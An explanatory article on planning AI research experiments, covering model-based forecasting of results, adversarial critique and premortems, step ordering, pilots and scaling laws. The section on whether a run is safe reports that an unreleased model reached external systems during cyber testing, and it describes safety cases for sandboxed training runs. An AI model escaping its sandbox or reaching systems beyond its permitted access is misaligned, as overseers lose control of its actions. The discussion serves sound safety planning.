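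Claude Opus 5 made the forecasts. In one condition it was given only the setting and the proposed change. In the other it was also given between 34 and 536 records of earlier experiments in the same setting. The table compares both conditions with choosing at random and includes the standard deviation of repeated reference runs where available.

| Setting | Random choice | Forecast without records | Forecast with records | Run-to-run noise |
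|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 | 0.0054 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model (bits per byte) | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | – |
| Training on mathematics (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 | – |
| Speeding up a finished model (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 | 0.56 |

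Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, and tokens are the word fragments that it produces. Records cut regret by an average of 58% compared with forecasting without them. For the small pretraining model and the mathematics training, regret without records was already smaller than the noise in a single run, so a team running its three choices once each would probably not notice the improvement. The "best" experiment in each group may also have come first partly by luck. The coding result is more encouraging, because those experiments used the most compute (about 400 GPU-hours each on average) and the forecaster had only 34 records to learn from.

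Experiments from elsewhere may help a team that has few records of its own. Wang and colleagues gave the forecaster 244 records from four other pretraining settings and none from the one it had to predict. Average regret fell from 0.0025 to 0.0012, compared with 0.0111 for random choice, though regret rose slightly in one of the five settings. All five were small pretraining setups that shared the same tests, so it is much less clear that pretraining records would help with, say, a safety experiment.

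Access to records of past experiments mattered more than which language model made the predictions. On the small pretraining model, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models by how well their predicted order matched the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match. The worst model with records scored 0.64, slightly above the best model without them, which scored 0.62. A team should probably organize its old experiment logs before it pays for a better model.

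### What pilots add to a forecast

Researchers can also gather evidence specifically to inform a forecast. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues added a forecaster to an AI agent that writes and runs machine-learning code. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks. At each step it produced 15 candidate programs, and the forecaster chose which one to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The researchers used comparisons because their models were unreliable at predicting actual scores.

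Without a forecaster, the agent reached an average score of 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. It reached 0.711 with a forecaster that only read the code and earlier results, and 0.729 with one that could also run pilots of about five minutes. An agent that could run all 15 programs at every step and keep the best, without the extra runs counting against its budget, reached 0.748. The reading-only forecaster therefore achieved about 42% of the possible improvement, and the one with pilots about 70%.

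The agent guided by the forecaster that only read reached the unguided agent's 24-hour score in 14.9 hours, and the agent guided by the forecaster with pilots reached it in 15.5. The pilots used time that the agent could have spent on full runs, so they slowed it down at first and helped later. A team with a deadline a few weeks away might reasonably skip them.

The differences are small enough to treat with some caution. On a randomly chosen task, a run guided by either forecaster had about a 59% chance of beating an unguided run, and both 95% intervals start barely above 50%. The evidence that pilots improve the forecasts themselves is stronger. On pairs of programs from earlier searches, the same model chose correctly about 65% of the time by reading alone and 79% of the time with five-minute pilots. Allowing four hours raised its accuracy only to 84%.

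Foster and colleagues also found that combining forecasts helped slightly. Three models scored between 64.7% and 67.4% individually, while a majority vote scored 68.0% and giving one model all three sets of arguments to judge scored 69.4%. Accuracy varied more with how many earlier results a model cited in its explanation. Choices that cited at least five were right 81% of the time, against 65% for choices that cited none. Models may cite more evidence when the choice is easy, but asking each forecaster which past results support their number takes almost no effort.

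### How well people do

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to forecast results in their own areas. Each saw pairs of ideas from published papers and predicted which had performed better on a set of tests. Five people judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

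The experts barely agreed with each other. Their votes matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people flipping coins. Picking the best forecaster on each topic after seeing the answers raises accuracy to 60%, but some of those forecasters were probably just lucky.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, it scored about 52%. The test counted an answer as wrong if the model picked a different idea when the order of the two was swapped. Random answers would score 25% under that rule, so the untrained model may have been better at predicting results than its score suggests.

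Researchers may be better at forecasting than these results suggest. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-30s to the mid-60s in percent. The experts also spent only a few minutes judging strangers' ideas from summaries, while a team that has worked on a problem for a year knows its own code and data far better. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a senior researcher's instinct without a record of how that person's forecasts have turned out.

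People may be better than models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts and models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Experts were right about 20% of the time and models between 14% and 26%. But experts were right 80% of the time on the outcomes they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered impossible to predict, whereas the models' judgments of predictability were not a reliable guide to their accuracy. Teams could sensibly use models to help rank experiments and ask people which forecasts to trust.

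### From hours to months

None of these studies tested forecasts of runs that lasted months, and none focused on safety experiments. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. The coding experiments of Wang and colleagues would have taken about two days each on eight GPUs. Wen and colleagues came closest to months-long experiments in human effort, since their unpublished ideas took researchers an average of 103 hours each to test. Their system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Alignment was one of the five topics their experts judged, but 45 pairs are too few to divide by topic.

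Predictions are likely to be less accurate for long runs, partly because there are fewer records to learn from. At six full runs a year, a team would need more than five years to collect even the 34 records that helped with the coding experiments. The candidates will also be more alike, because a team considering a two-month run has usually already thrown out the bad ideas. Bansal and colleagues deliberately included changes meant to do harm, which widened the range of results and made the good ones easier to pick out. If the predictable differences between candidates were half as large and the unpredictable part stayed the same, an R² of 0.49 would fall to about 0.19.

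On the other hand, a team preparing a long run usually has pilot results and weeks of discussion to draw on, which most forecasters in these studies did not have. It can also update its forecast during the run. It is not yet known whether these advantages make up for the lack of records, so each team will have to find out by scoring its own forecasts.

Similar methods might work for forecasting an average rate of unsafe answers, because it resembles the scores in these studies. Rare dangerous behaviour doesn't resemble them and is harder to forecast. If 2% of changes make a model dangerous, a forecaster who calls every change harmless will be right 98% of the time and never give a useful warning. The team should look at how its forecasters rated the few changes that did turn out dangerous, and it may have to wait a long time for enough such changes. People outside the team may also want measured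 evidence before a release, however confident the forecasters are.

The team with 16 candidates should forecast the results of all of them, drop those with almost no chance of changing its plans, and use the ranking of the rest to decide which to examine more closely. In a simple model, if the forecasts had an R² of 0.49, the top-ranked candidate would deliver about 70% of the best one's advantage over the average, but the team doesn't yet know the R² of its own forecasts.

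### Do forecasts favour familiar ideas?

A forecaster learns from past experiments, so it may favor candidates that resemble past successes. If the team runs only those candidates, it never collects the results that would correct the bias.

The evidence that models favour familiar ideas is mixed. When Wen and colleagues gave their untrained model only the abstracts of earlier papers, it favoured older ideas and its accuracy fell from 42% to 39%. Summaries of the full papers reduced the bias and raised accuracy to 53%. Their trained system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. It slightly favoured complicated and specialised ideas, so a team that checks only for a bias towards familiar ideas may miss other biases.

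Predictions based on similar past experiments can also be badly wrong when circumstances change. One case from Wang and colleagues concerned whether a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, would help in a setting that already used Muon. A simple statistical method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, based on similar changes elsewhere, most of which had helped. The variant actually made results worse by 0.036, close to the 0.035 decline that the language model had predicted without any records.

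Even an unbiased forecaster is usually less certain about unfamiliar candidates, and ranking by expected result alone ignores this. One common remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each candidate's score, such as half its standard deviation. Candidates A and B from the first section both have an expected value of 2 points, with standard deviations of 2 and 6, so their scores would become 3 and 5. One drawback is that someone has to choose the size of the bonus.

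The value-of-information calculation avoids this. Suppose that adopting either change has drawbacks equivalent to losing 3 points of safety improvement. The team wouldn't adopt A or B untested, because each is expected to gain only 2 points. If a full run gave a reliable result, the team would adopt A in the half of cases where it gains 4 points, for an average benefit of 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5 points. It would adopt B in the tenth of cases where it gains 20, for an average benefit of 0.1 × (20 − 3) = 1.7 points. The team should therefore use the run to test B, since it can decline to adopt it if it fails.

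People have a reason to exaggerate how uncertain their favourite idea is, since a wide enough range of possible results makes almost any candidate look valuable. The team can check for this using its record of past forecasts. If someone regularly claims a 10% chance of a 20-point gain, about one such claim in ten should come true, although it may take dozens of claims to tell whether 10% is accurate or too optimistic. Until then, the team can compare the claim with how often similar long shots have succeeded in its pilots, and ask someone with no stake in the idea for a separate forecast.

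## Having critics challenge the plan before the run starts

A good forecast doesn't help much if a flaw in the experiment makes the result meaningless. In *adversarial planning*, a team assigns someone to find what is wrong with a proposed experiment before funding it. Because finding faults is that person's job, nobody has to volunteer for the awkward role of critic.

One round needs three people:

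1. The proposer writes down the question, the design, the expected results and the cost.
2. A critic who had no part in the plan gives, in writing, the best alternative explanation for each possible result, a cheaper experiment that would tell the team as much, the likeliest fault in the implementation, and the reason a null result (one that shows no effect) would persuade nobody.
3. The proposer revises the plan, or explains why an objection doesn't matter.
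4. A third person decides whether to fund the full run, pay for a pilot first, or drop the candidate.

The proposer usually wants the run too much to decide fairly whether it should go ahead. A critic with the power to decide could win any argument by refusing to approve it.

### One candidate through a full round

Suppose one of the team's 16 candidate experiments would replace 1% of the pretraining text with artificial documents in which AI systems respond well to dangerous requests. The proposer plans to train a model on the new mix for two months, give it 500 harmful requests, and compare it with the current model. The proposer expects unsafe answers to fall by 5 points, which would exceed the team's 3-point threshold.

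| Critic's task | What the critic writes | What the proposer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a fall in unsafe answers another way | The model may have learned to refuse everything, or any clean, well-written text may help | Adds harmless requests to the test, and a comparison model that gets equally clean documents about gardening |
| Explain no change another way | Post-training may wipe out the effect | Tests the model before and after post-training |
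| Explain a rise another way | The documents may teach the model how to do dangerous things | Cuts the technical details from the documents |
| Find a cheaper experiment | Continue training a saved copy of the current model for a few days | Plans a one-week pilot, with half the time for each set of documents |
| Name the likeliest fault | The data pipeline deletes near-duplicates, and documents written from one template may look like duplicates | Counts how many documents survive before training starts |
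| Say why a null result would persuade nobody | 500 requests are too few to rule out a 5-point cut | Uses 5,000 requests |

Arithmetic supports the objection to 500 requests. At the current model's unsafe rate of 30%, chance alone gives a score on 500 requests a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 500), or about 2 points. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, which rises to 3.2 with run-to-run noise of 1 point per model. If the team measured no difference, the 95% range for the true effect would run from a 6-point rise to a 6-point cut, so the proposer could still believe in a 5-point cut. With 5,000 requests, the range shrinks to about 3.3 points either way. Measuring no difference would then be strong evidence against a 5-point cut, though it wouldn't quite rule out a 3-point cut, the threshold for adopting the change.

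The third person funds the pilot. The full run will follow only if the AI documents cut unsafe answers by at least 2 points more than the gardening documents do, and the model doesn't refuse many more harmless requests. The pilot is an imperfect substitute for the full run, since documents added late in training may work differently from documents mixed in from the start. But under the original plan, the team would have used eight weeks of hardware and still been unable to tell a safer model from one that refuses everything.

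### The premortem

A team can also ask everyone to act as a critic. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting in which the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every possible reason, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

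In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein picked the case to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often premortems help, but it does show how a team can have a fix that doesn't reach the plan.

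The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants actually produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Critics who use a premortem may therefore raise more objections, but that may not improve the experiment.

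Collins also describes a more useful test from 2016, by Gallop and Bischoff. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and the others used ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible and suggested better changes to the plan. The premortem teams were also better at spotting serious risks that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. Of the premortem studies, this is the closest to reviewing a technical experiment, but it only scored the teams' suggestions and didn't test them by carrying out the plan.

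Other studies measured confidence. Collins reports that when 178 students assessed a flu lockdown plan, a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a cybersecurity plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, and neither result shows whether they were.

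*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their overconfidence, but also tended to make them blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A researcher doing the same might write "the cluster could crash" and leave out "my test can't distinguish safety from refusal". This is a good reason to have a separate critic, who has less stake in the plan.

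### When the critic holds a rival theory

A colleague who thinks the proposer is wrong has a motive to look hard for faults in the plan. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a test together. They choose one whose outcome they predict differently and agree in advance how they will interpret the result.

A well-known and very expensive example comes from neuroscience. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared two accounts of how brain activity produces experience in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Stanislas Dehaene advocates global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a large part. Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory,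 which ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system work together. Its supporters look for consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. The paper's 41 authors include Dehaene, Tononi and researchers committed to neither theory.

The project, known as Cogitate, began in 2019, according to Our Narratives. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results came out. The researchers showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skull. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, each method had its own participants, and independent laboratories collected the data.

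Supporters of the workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would show another burst of activity when an image disappeared. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while people saw the image. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither prediction was fully confirmed. The missing burst was hard to blame on the equipment, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared and other areas responded when the images disappeared.

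Supporters of integrated information theory conceded that the results did not support its prediction about synchronisation, but they counted two other predictions as confirmed and argued that the results favoured the theory overall. Supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation. The consortium declined to name a winner, reasoning that a failed prediction can weaken a theory without refuting it.

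Six years of work left the matter unsettled, partly because each theory needs extra assumptions to get from an account of consciousness to a prediction about a brain recording. Supporters can give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory. Some other theories also predict prefrontal activity, so confirming that prediction would not have singled out the workspace theory. Ferrante and colleagues called for a quantitative framework for testing theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates.

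An AI team's job is easier because it only has to decide what to train next. Suppose the proposer thinks the artificial documents teach the model something general, and predicts a 5-point cut even on kinds of request that the documents never mention. A colleague thinks the model only copies refusals it has read, and predicts no cut on those requests. If the team tests 5,000 of them and measures a 4-point cut, that result is about 14 times as likely under the proposer's prediction as under the colleague's. With 500 requests, it is only about twice as likely, and the colleague could reasonably refuse to concede. Before the run, both should write down which results would change their minds and what the team would do next in each case. Cogitate also agreed on pass marks in advance, but no decision depended on them.

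### Language models as planners and critics

A team short of people can give some of these roles to language models. SkillsMP's *Adversarial Planner*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, has one agent write a plan that states what would disprove the hypothesis and lists every factual assumption behind the design. A script rejects experiment plans that lack a hypothesis or a condition for stopping. Another agent then checks each assumption against documentation and code. The author added this check after a wrong choice of model layer and a mistaken belief about what some software could do invalidated an experiment.

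Three more agents criticise the corrected plan separately. One looks at the design, one at the measurements, and one at alternative explanations. None of them sees the planner's reasoning or the others' reports, and the harshest verdict counts. The planner can revise the plan at most three times, and a person makes the final decision. After the code is written, another agent compares it with the approved plan. SkillsMP gives no measurements of how well any of this works.

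*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write research plans. The models were given only the idea behind each of 200 papers from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and wrote a plan for each. Another model graded the plans against yes/no questions drawn from the published papers. On ten plans that people also graded, the automatic grader agreed with the human graders about 91% of the time.

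GPT-5 did best, with an average score of 62%. It satisfied 71% of the questions about methods, 57% of those about experiments and 48% of those about earlier literature. Letting it search for and read papers made no difference overall, and Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes picked up irrelevant details from what they read. One paper examined whether a model's answers are still useful after an attack bypasses its safeguards. For that paper, GPT-5 proposed a workable way to train the refusals, but it didn't plan to check whether the attacks reduced performance more on harder questions, an omission a human critic could have caught quickly.

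Newer models may well score higher. The scores are also biased against sound plans that differ from what the paper's researchers did. Huang and colleagues graded the plans without running them, so a high score doesn't mean that the experiment would have worked. Nor does it mean that the same model would be good at criticising someone else's plan.

### Whether a review pays for itself

None of these studies compares adversarial planning with ordinary planning for training runs. A single team could hardly do such a trial, since at six full runs a year it would take decades to detect a modest difference. For now, the case for adversarial planning rests on indirect evidence and on how little time criticism takes. If one plan in five has a flaw that would ruin an eight-week run, and the critic finds half of these flaws, each review saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.8 weeks of hardware time.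 That seems worth a few days of three people's time, provided the review doesn't also reject good experiments.

The team can test its critics on old plans. It gives them a mix of plans whose runs failed because of a flaw and plans whose runs went well, without telling them which is which. It then measures how many of the real flaws each critic finds and how often each one condemns a sound design.

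### How criticism fails

Critics often share the proposer's blind spots. If three critics each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and they err independently, all three miss it only 12.5% of the time. If they all learned the same habits on the same project, the figure could be close to 50%. Agents running on the same language model have this problem too. Hiding the planner's reasoning from a critic doesn't solve it, because that doesn't give the critic any knowledge the planner lacked.

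Old plans with known flaws can show whether two critics tend to miss the same things. Suppose each critic finds six of a plan's ten flaws. If their misses are independent, only one or two flaws should get past both of them. If both miss the same four, the second critic adds nothing. The remedy is to bring in someone from another project, or a model from another developer, and to check facts against the code where possible instead of asking for another opinion.

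Critics can also reject every unusual idea, because a clever critic can find an alternative explanation for almost anything, and an unfamiliar design has no record of success to counter the objection. The SkillsMP procedure risks this because it gives the critic who looks for alternative explanations five points for every issue found, and one bad verdict sends the plan back. If each of three critics independently objected to one sound plan in five, only 0.8³, or 51%, of sound plans would pass the first time.

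It helps to have critics explain what difference each objection makes. An objection should stop a run only if it would change how the team acts on the result and the proposer can't reasonably fix the problem. The decision-maker should also compare the proposed experiment with the best other use of the same eight weeks, which will have flaws too. About once every six months, the team should pilot an experiment that its critics rejected, to check whether they were wrong.

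Criticism can also become a ritual, in which people list risks and then run the experiment as planned. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026) recommends turning each likely cause of failure into a warning sign to watch for, a response, a person responsible and a condition for giving up, which for a training run becomes a stopping rule. The team should also count how many reviews changed anything. If ten plans in a row pass unchanged, the proposers may be unusually good, but more likely the reviews happen after everyone has already decided.

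### Whether the run itself is safe

Critics now have to ask whether a run is safe to carry out, as well as whether its result would be worth having. Until recently they could mostly assume that the experiment would stay inside the laboratory's own computers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

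Safety-critical industries have long used *safety cases* for a similar purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A team can write the same kind of argument for a training run. The proposer states what the model will be able to access, what stops it from accessing anything else, who will monitor it, and how quickly they can shut it down. The critic looks for a way around each safeguard and asks for evidence that someone has tested it.

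For the candidate with the artificial documents, this might take an hour, because the model only reads and writes text and has no tools. A run that trains agents to break into computers needs far more scrutiny, and so does its pilot, since even a small run with an open network connection can do harm in its first hour. The team should settle this question separately from the value of the result. Otherwise, a proposer could argue that an exciting enough hypothesis makes up for a weak sandbox.

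## Ordering the steps and testing at small scale first

A plan that has withstood criticism still has several steps, and often all of them have to work. For the candidate experiment with artificial documents, the team has to write the documents, get them through the data pipeline, and build a test that distinguishes a safer model from one that refuses everything. If one of these steps fails, most of the time spent on the others is lost, so their order matters.

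### Which step to do first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt advises doing first whatever is most informative per unit of time. This favours steps that are quick and steps that are likely to fail. Steinhardt used to begin with the easy parts, and he would often reach the hard part, hit a fundamental obstacle and have to scrap the whole plan. The hardest step isn't always the best place to start, though, because some steps are hard only because they take days of careful work that will almost certainly succeed.

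He gives two ways to calculate this and applies both to a two-step project. The easy step takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success. The hard step takes four hours and has a 40% chance.

The first method is to calculate how much time the team would save on average if the first step failed and they could skip the second. If they do the easy step first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and they avoid the 240-minute hard step, for an average saving of 24 minutes. If they do the hard step first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and they avoid the 30-minute easy step, for an average saving of 18 minutes. So the easy step should come first.

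The second method ranks steps by their failure rate per minute of work. If a step takes *t* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, its failure rate is −ln(*p*) ÷ *t*. The rate is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy step and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard step should come first.

The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about when a failure shows. Under the first method's assumption, the team finds out only at the end of a step, so the hard step always takes the full four hours. Under the second's, a failure can show at any moment, so the hard step lasts only about 157 minutes on average. In this example, the better order under each assumption saves little time: six minutes out of about 250 under the first, and just over one minute out of about 170 under the second.

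Steinhardt says that the first method quickly becomes impractical, because the team would have to compare every possible order, and ten steps can go in about 3.6 million orders. In fact there is a shortcut. Suppose step *i* comes just before step *j*. If the team reaches them, the two together take *t*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>j</sub> on average, since *j* happens only if *i* succeeds. Swapping them changes this to *t*<sub>j</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub>, and changes nothing before or after them. The original order is better when

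*t*<sub>i</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) < *t*<sub>j</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)

The team can minimize the expected time by dividing each step's time by its probability of failure and doing the steps in order from the lowest result to the highest. In any other order, the team could swap two neighbouring steps without losing time. In Steinhardt's example, the easy step scores 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 and the hard one 240 ÷ 0.6 = 400, so the easy step goes first. Operations researchers have studied this problem as "least-cost testing sequences" since at least Mitten's work in 1960.

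The same rule covers the second assumption if the team uses the average time a step will take, counting attempts that fail early. The easy step then scores about 285 and the hard one about 262, which agrees with the failure rates. Crashes and broken code usually show up early, but the team may not find out that a candidate doesn't make the model safer until the final test.

### Checking a step before doing it

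The rule assumes that the steps can go in any order, that they fail independently and that one failure ends the project. The first assumption is often false in real projects, because nobody can train on documents that don't exist yet. Steinhardt expects a larger gain from looking for a quick way to check whether each step will work, and running all of these checks before completing any step. For example, someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before spending days on the rest.

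Suppose writing all the artificial documents takes ten days, with a 30% chance that they turn out unusable, and building the safety test takes three days, with a 20% chance of failure. Dividing days by the chance of failure gives scores of 33 and 15, so the test should come first, and the two steps take 11 days on average. If the team can discover unusable documents by writing a small batch and running it through the pipeline in half a day, that check scores less than 2 and should go first, which lowers the average to 8.2 days.

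Steinhardt also suggests measuring a ceiling on performance by cheating. The safety-training team could train its current model directly on good answers to the test's own requests. Nobody would release that model, but if its unsafe answers fall by only 2 points, something is probably wrong with the test or the training code, and a candidate trained without cheating is unlikely to reach the 3-point threshold.

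Steinhardt writes that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and that he then finished a project every four months on average. He credits other changes too, and one person's experience is weak evidence for his claim that the approach should at least double most people's productivity. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that claim, but its inputs are guesses about times and probabilities. Steinhardt found that time estimates improve with practice, and his own are off by about 30% on average when he has been practising.

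### Whether a small ranking holds at full size

The full run is the longest step in most of these projects, so teams run pilots first, often at several model sizes. They test many candidates on the smallest models and move only the better ones up to larger, more expensive runs. This works if the candidates rank in a similar order on small models and in the full run.

Teams can measure how well small-run results match large-run results by comparing every possible pair of candidates at both scales. The *decision accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the same candidate does better at both scales, with 50% expected from guessing.

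In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small models predict which pretraining data will work best for larger ones. At the Allen Institute for AI, they trained models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. To save computing, they stopped the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. They ranked the collections by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and treated the ranking at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three complete runs, as the correct one.

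Ranking the collections with models of 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right. Each small run needed about 2% of the computing of a large one, by the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens). If both sets of results follow bell curves, ranking 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to an R² of about 0.65. The best model in the earlier forecasting study achieved an R² of 0.49, which corresponds to about 75% of pairs by the same conversion.

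About 60 pairs were still in the wrong order, and a team should expect most of its mistakes to involve candidates with similar scores. If run-to-run noise is 1 point, running one pilot of each candidate will correctly order two candidates 98% of the time when they differ by 3 points, but only 76% of the time when they differ by 1 point. Pilots are therefore more useful for eliminating the bottom half of a list than for choosing between the top two.

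Each tenfold increase in computing improved decision accuracy by roughly the same amount. Magnusson and colleagues also found that an unfinished run of a larger model predicted about as well as a finished run of a smaller one that had used the same computing. A team can therefore pilot a candidate by training the full-size model for the first week of its eight, then continue from the saved copy if it decides to fund the rest. The team would have to plan for this from the start, because many training recipes lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule.

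The average combines tests with very different results. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted the order using about 1/100,000 of the computing of a large run. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

These results took about 820,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as Hugging Face used for the main run of a 3-billion-parameter model described below. Even so, the largest model is small by current standards, and every model had the same ratio of training text to parameters. Nobody knows whether predictions would still be right 80% of the time when going from 1 billion parameters to several hundred billion. The tests also measure knowledge and common sense, not safety.

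### Choosing a test that small models can pass or fail

Magnusson and colleagues noticed that predictable tests had low noise, a wide spread between candidates, or both. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), also from the Allen Institute for AI, turned this into a signal-to-noise ratio that a team can calculate before trusting a pilot. The *signal* is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the models' average score. The *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores across the last few saved copies of a run, divided by the average of those scores.

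Across the multiple-choice tests that Magnusson and colleagues had used, signal or noise alone explained little of the variation in decision accuracy, but their ratio explained about 63% of it. The noise measure compares saved copies from a single run, so it requires no extra training. To check whether it was a fair substitute for repeating a run, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting points and ten with different data orders. Tests that were noisy between saved copies were also noisy between these models (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The measure can therefore identify noisy tests, but a team still has to repeat a run to learn how large its run-to-run noise is.

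Suppose eight pilots give unsafe-answer rates between 24% and 32%, and the rate varies between saved copies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ratio of the pilots' range to that standard deviation is about 8. Eight identical candidates would have a ratio of nearly 3 on average from noise alone, because the gap between the highest and lowest of eight noisy numbers is usually wide, so a ratio of 3 would give the team no reason to prefer the winner.

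Removing questions can improve a test. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios in MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects, it predicted the order of large models better, raising decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the discarded subjects were probably just badly made. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the worst ratios. Averaging the scores of a model's last few saved copies, instead of using only the final one, also raised decision accuracy, from 68.9% to 71.3% when models of 60 million parameters predicted the order at 1 billion.

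Heineman and colleagues got a bigger improvement by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of counting how many answers it gets right. Small models may get every mathematics problem wrong, so that all candidates score zero, but one may still assign a higher probability to the correct answers than another. When models with 150 million parameters were used to predict results at 1 billion, the new measure raised average decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7%, and from 51% to 90% on one set of mathematics problems.

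Heineman and colleagues' definition of decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and the large models, so the 90% result shows that small models can predict which large model will assign higher probabilities to correct answers, but not which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested a harder prediction, using probabilities at small scale to predict accuracy at large scale. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two sets of coding problems but stayed near chance on two sets of mathematics problems.

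A safety team can do the same thing by measuring the probability that a model assigns to an unsafe answer, even if it rarely gives one. The team should first check, on models it has already trained, that this probability rises and falls with the rate of unsafe answers.

### Choosing runs to fit a scaling law

Sometimes the team wants to know how large an effect will be at full size, for example to decide whether it justifies the cost. The usual method is to fit a *scaling law*, a formula that describes how a result changes as runs get larger. A common one for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is

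L(C) = A ÷ C<sup>α</sup> + E

where C is the computing used. E is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and A and α describe how quickly the rest shrinks. The researcher estimates these three constants from small runs and then uses the formula to predict a large one.

Small runs can leave the prediction almost unconstrained. The table shows the loss given by two curves, one with A = 2, α = 0.3 and E = 2, and the other with A = 2.5, α = 0.22 and E = 1.5.

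| Computing (in units of the smallest run) | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.41 |
| 10,000 | 2.13 | 1.83 |

A hundred runs at the two smallest sizes would barely distinguish these curves, even though the curves predict very different results at size 10,000. One run at size 100 would distinguish them much better, if the noise is well below 0.1.

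Li, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this reasoning in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. After each run, their method refits the law from 64 different starting guesses and keeps several fits that agree with the data so far. It then estimates how much each possible next run would reduce uncertainty about the large runs that matter, both within each fit and between fits that disagree. It divides that reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4 and picks the run with the highest score. A run that costs ten times as much therefore needs about 2.5 times the estimated reduction to score the same.

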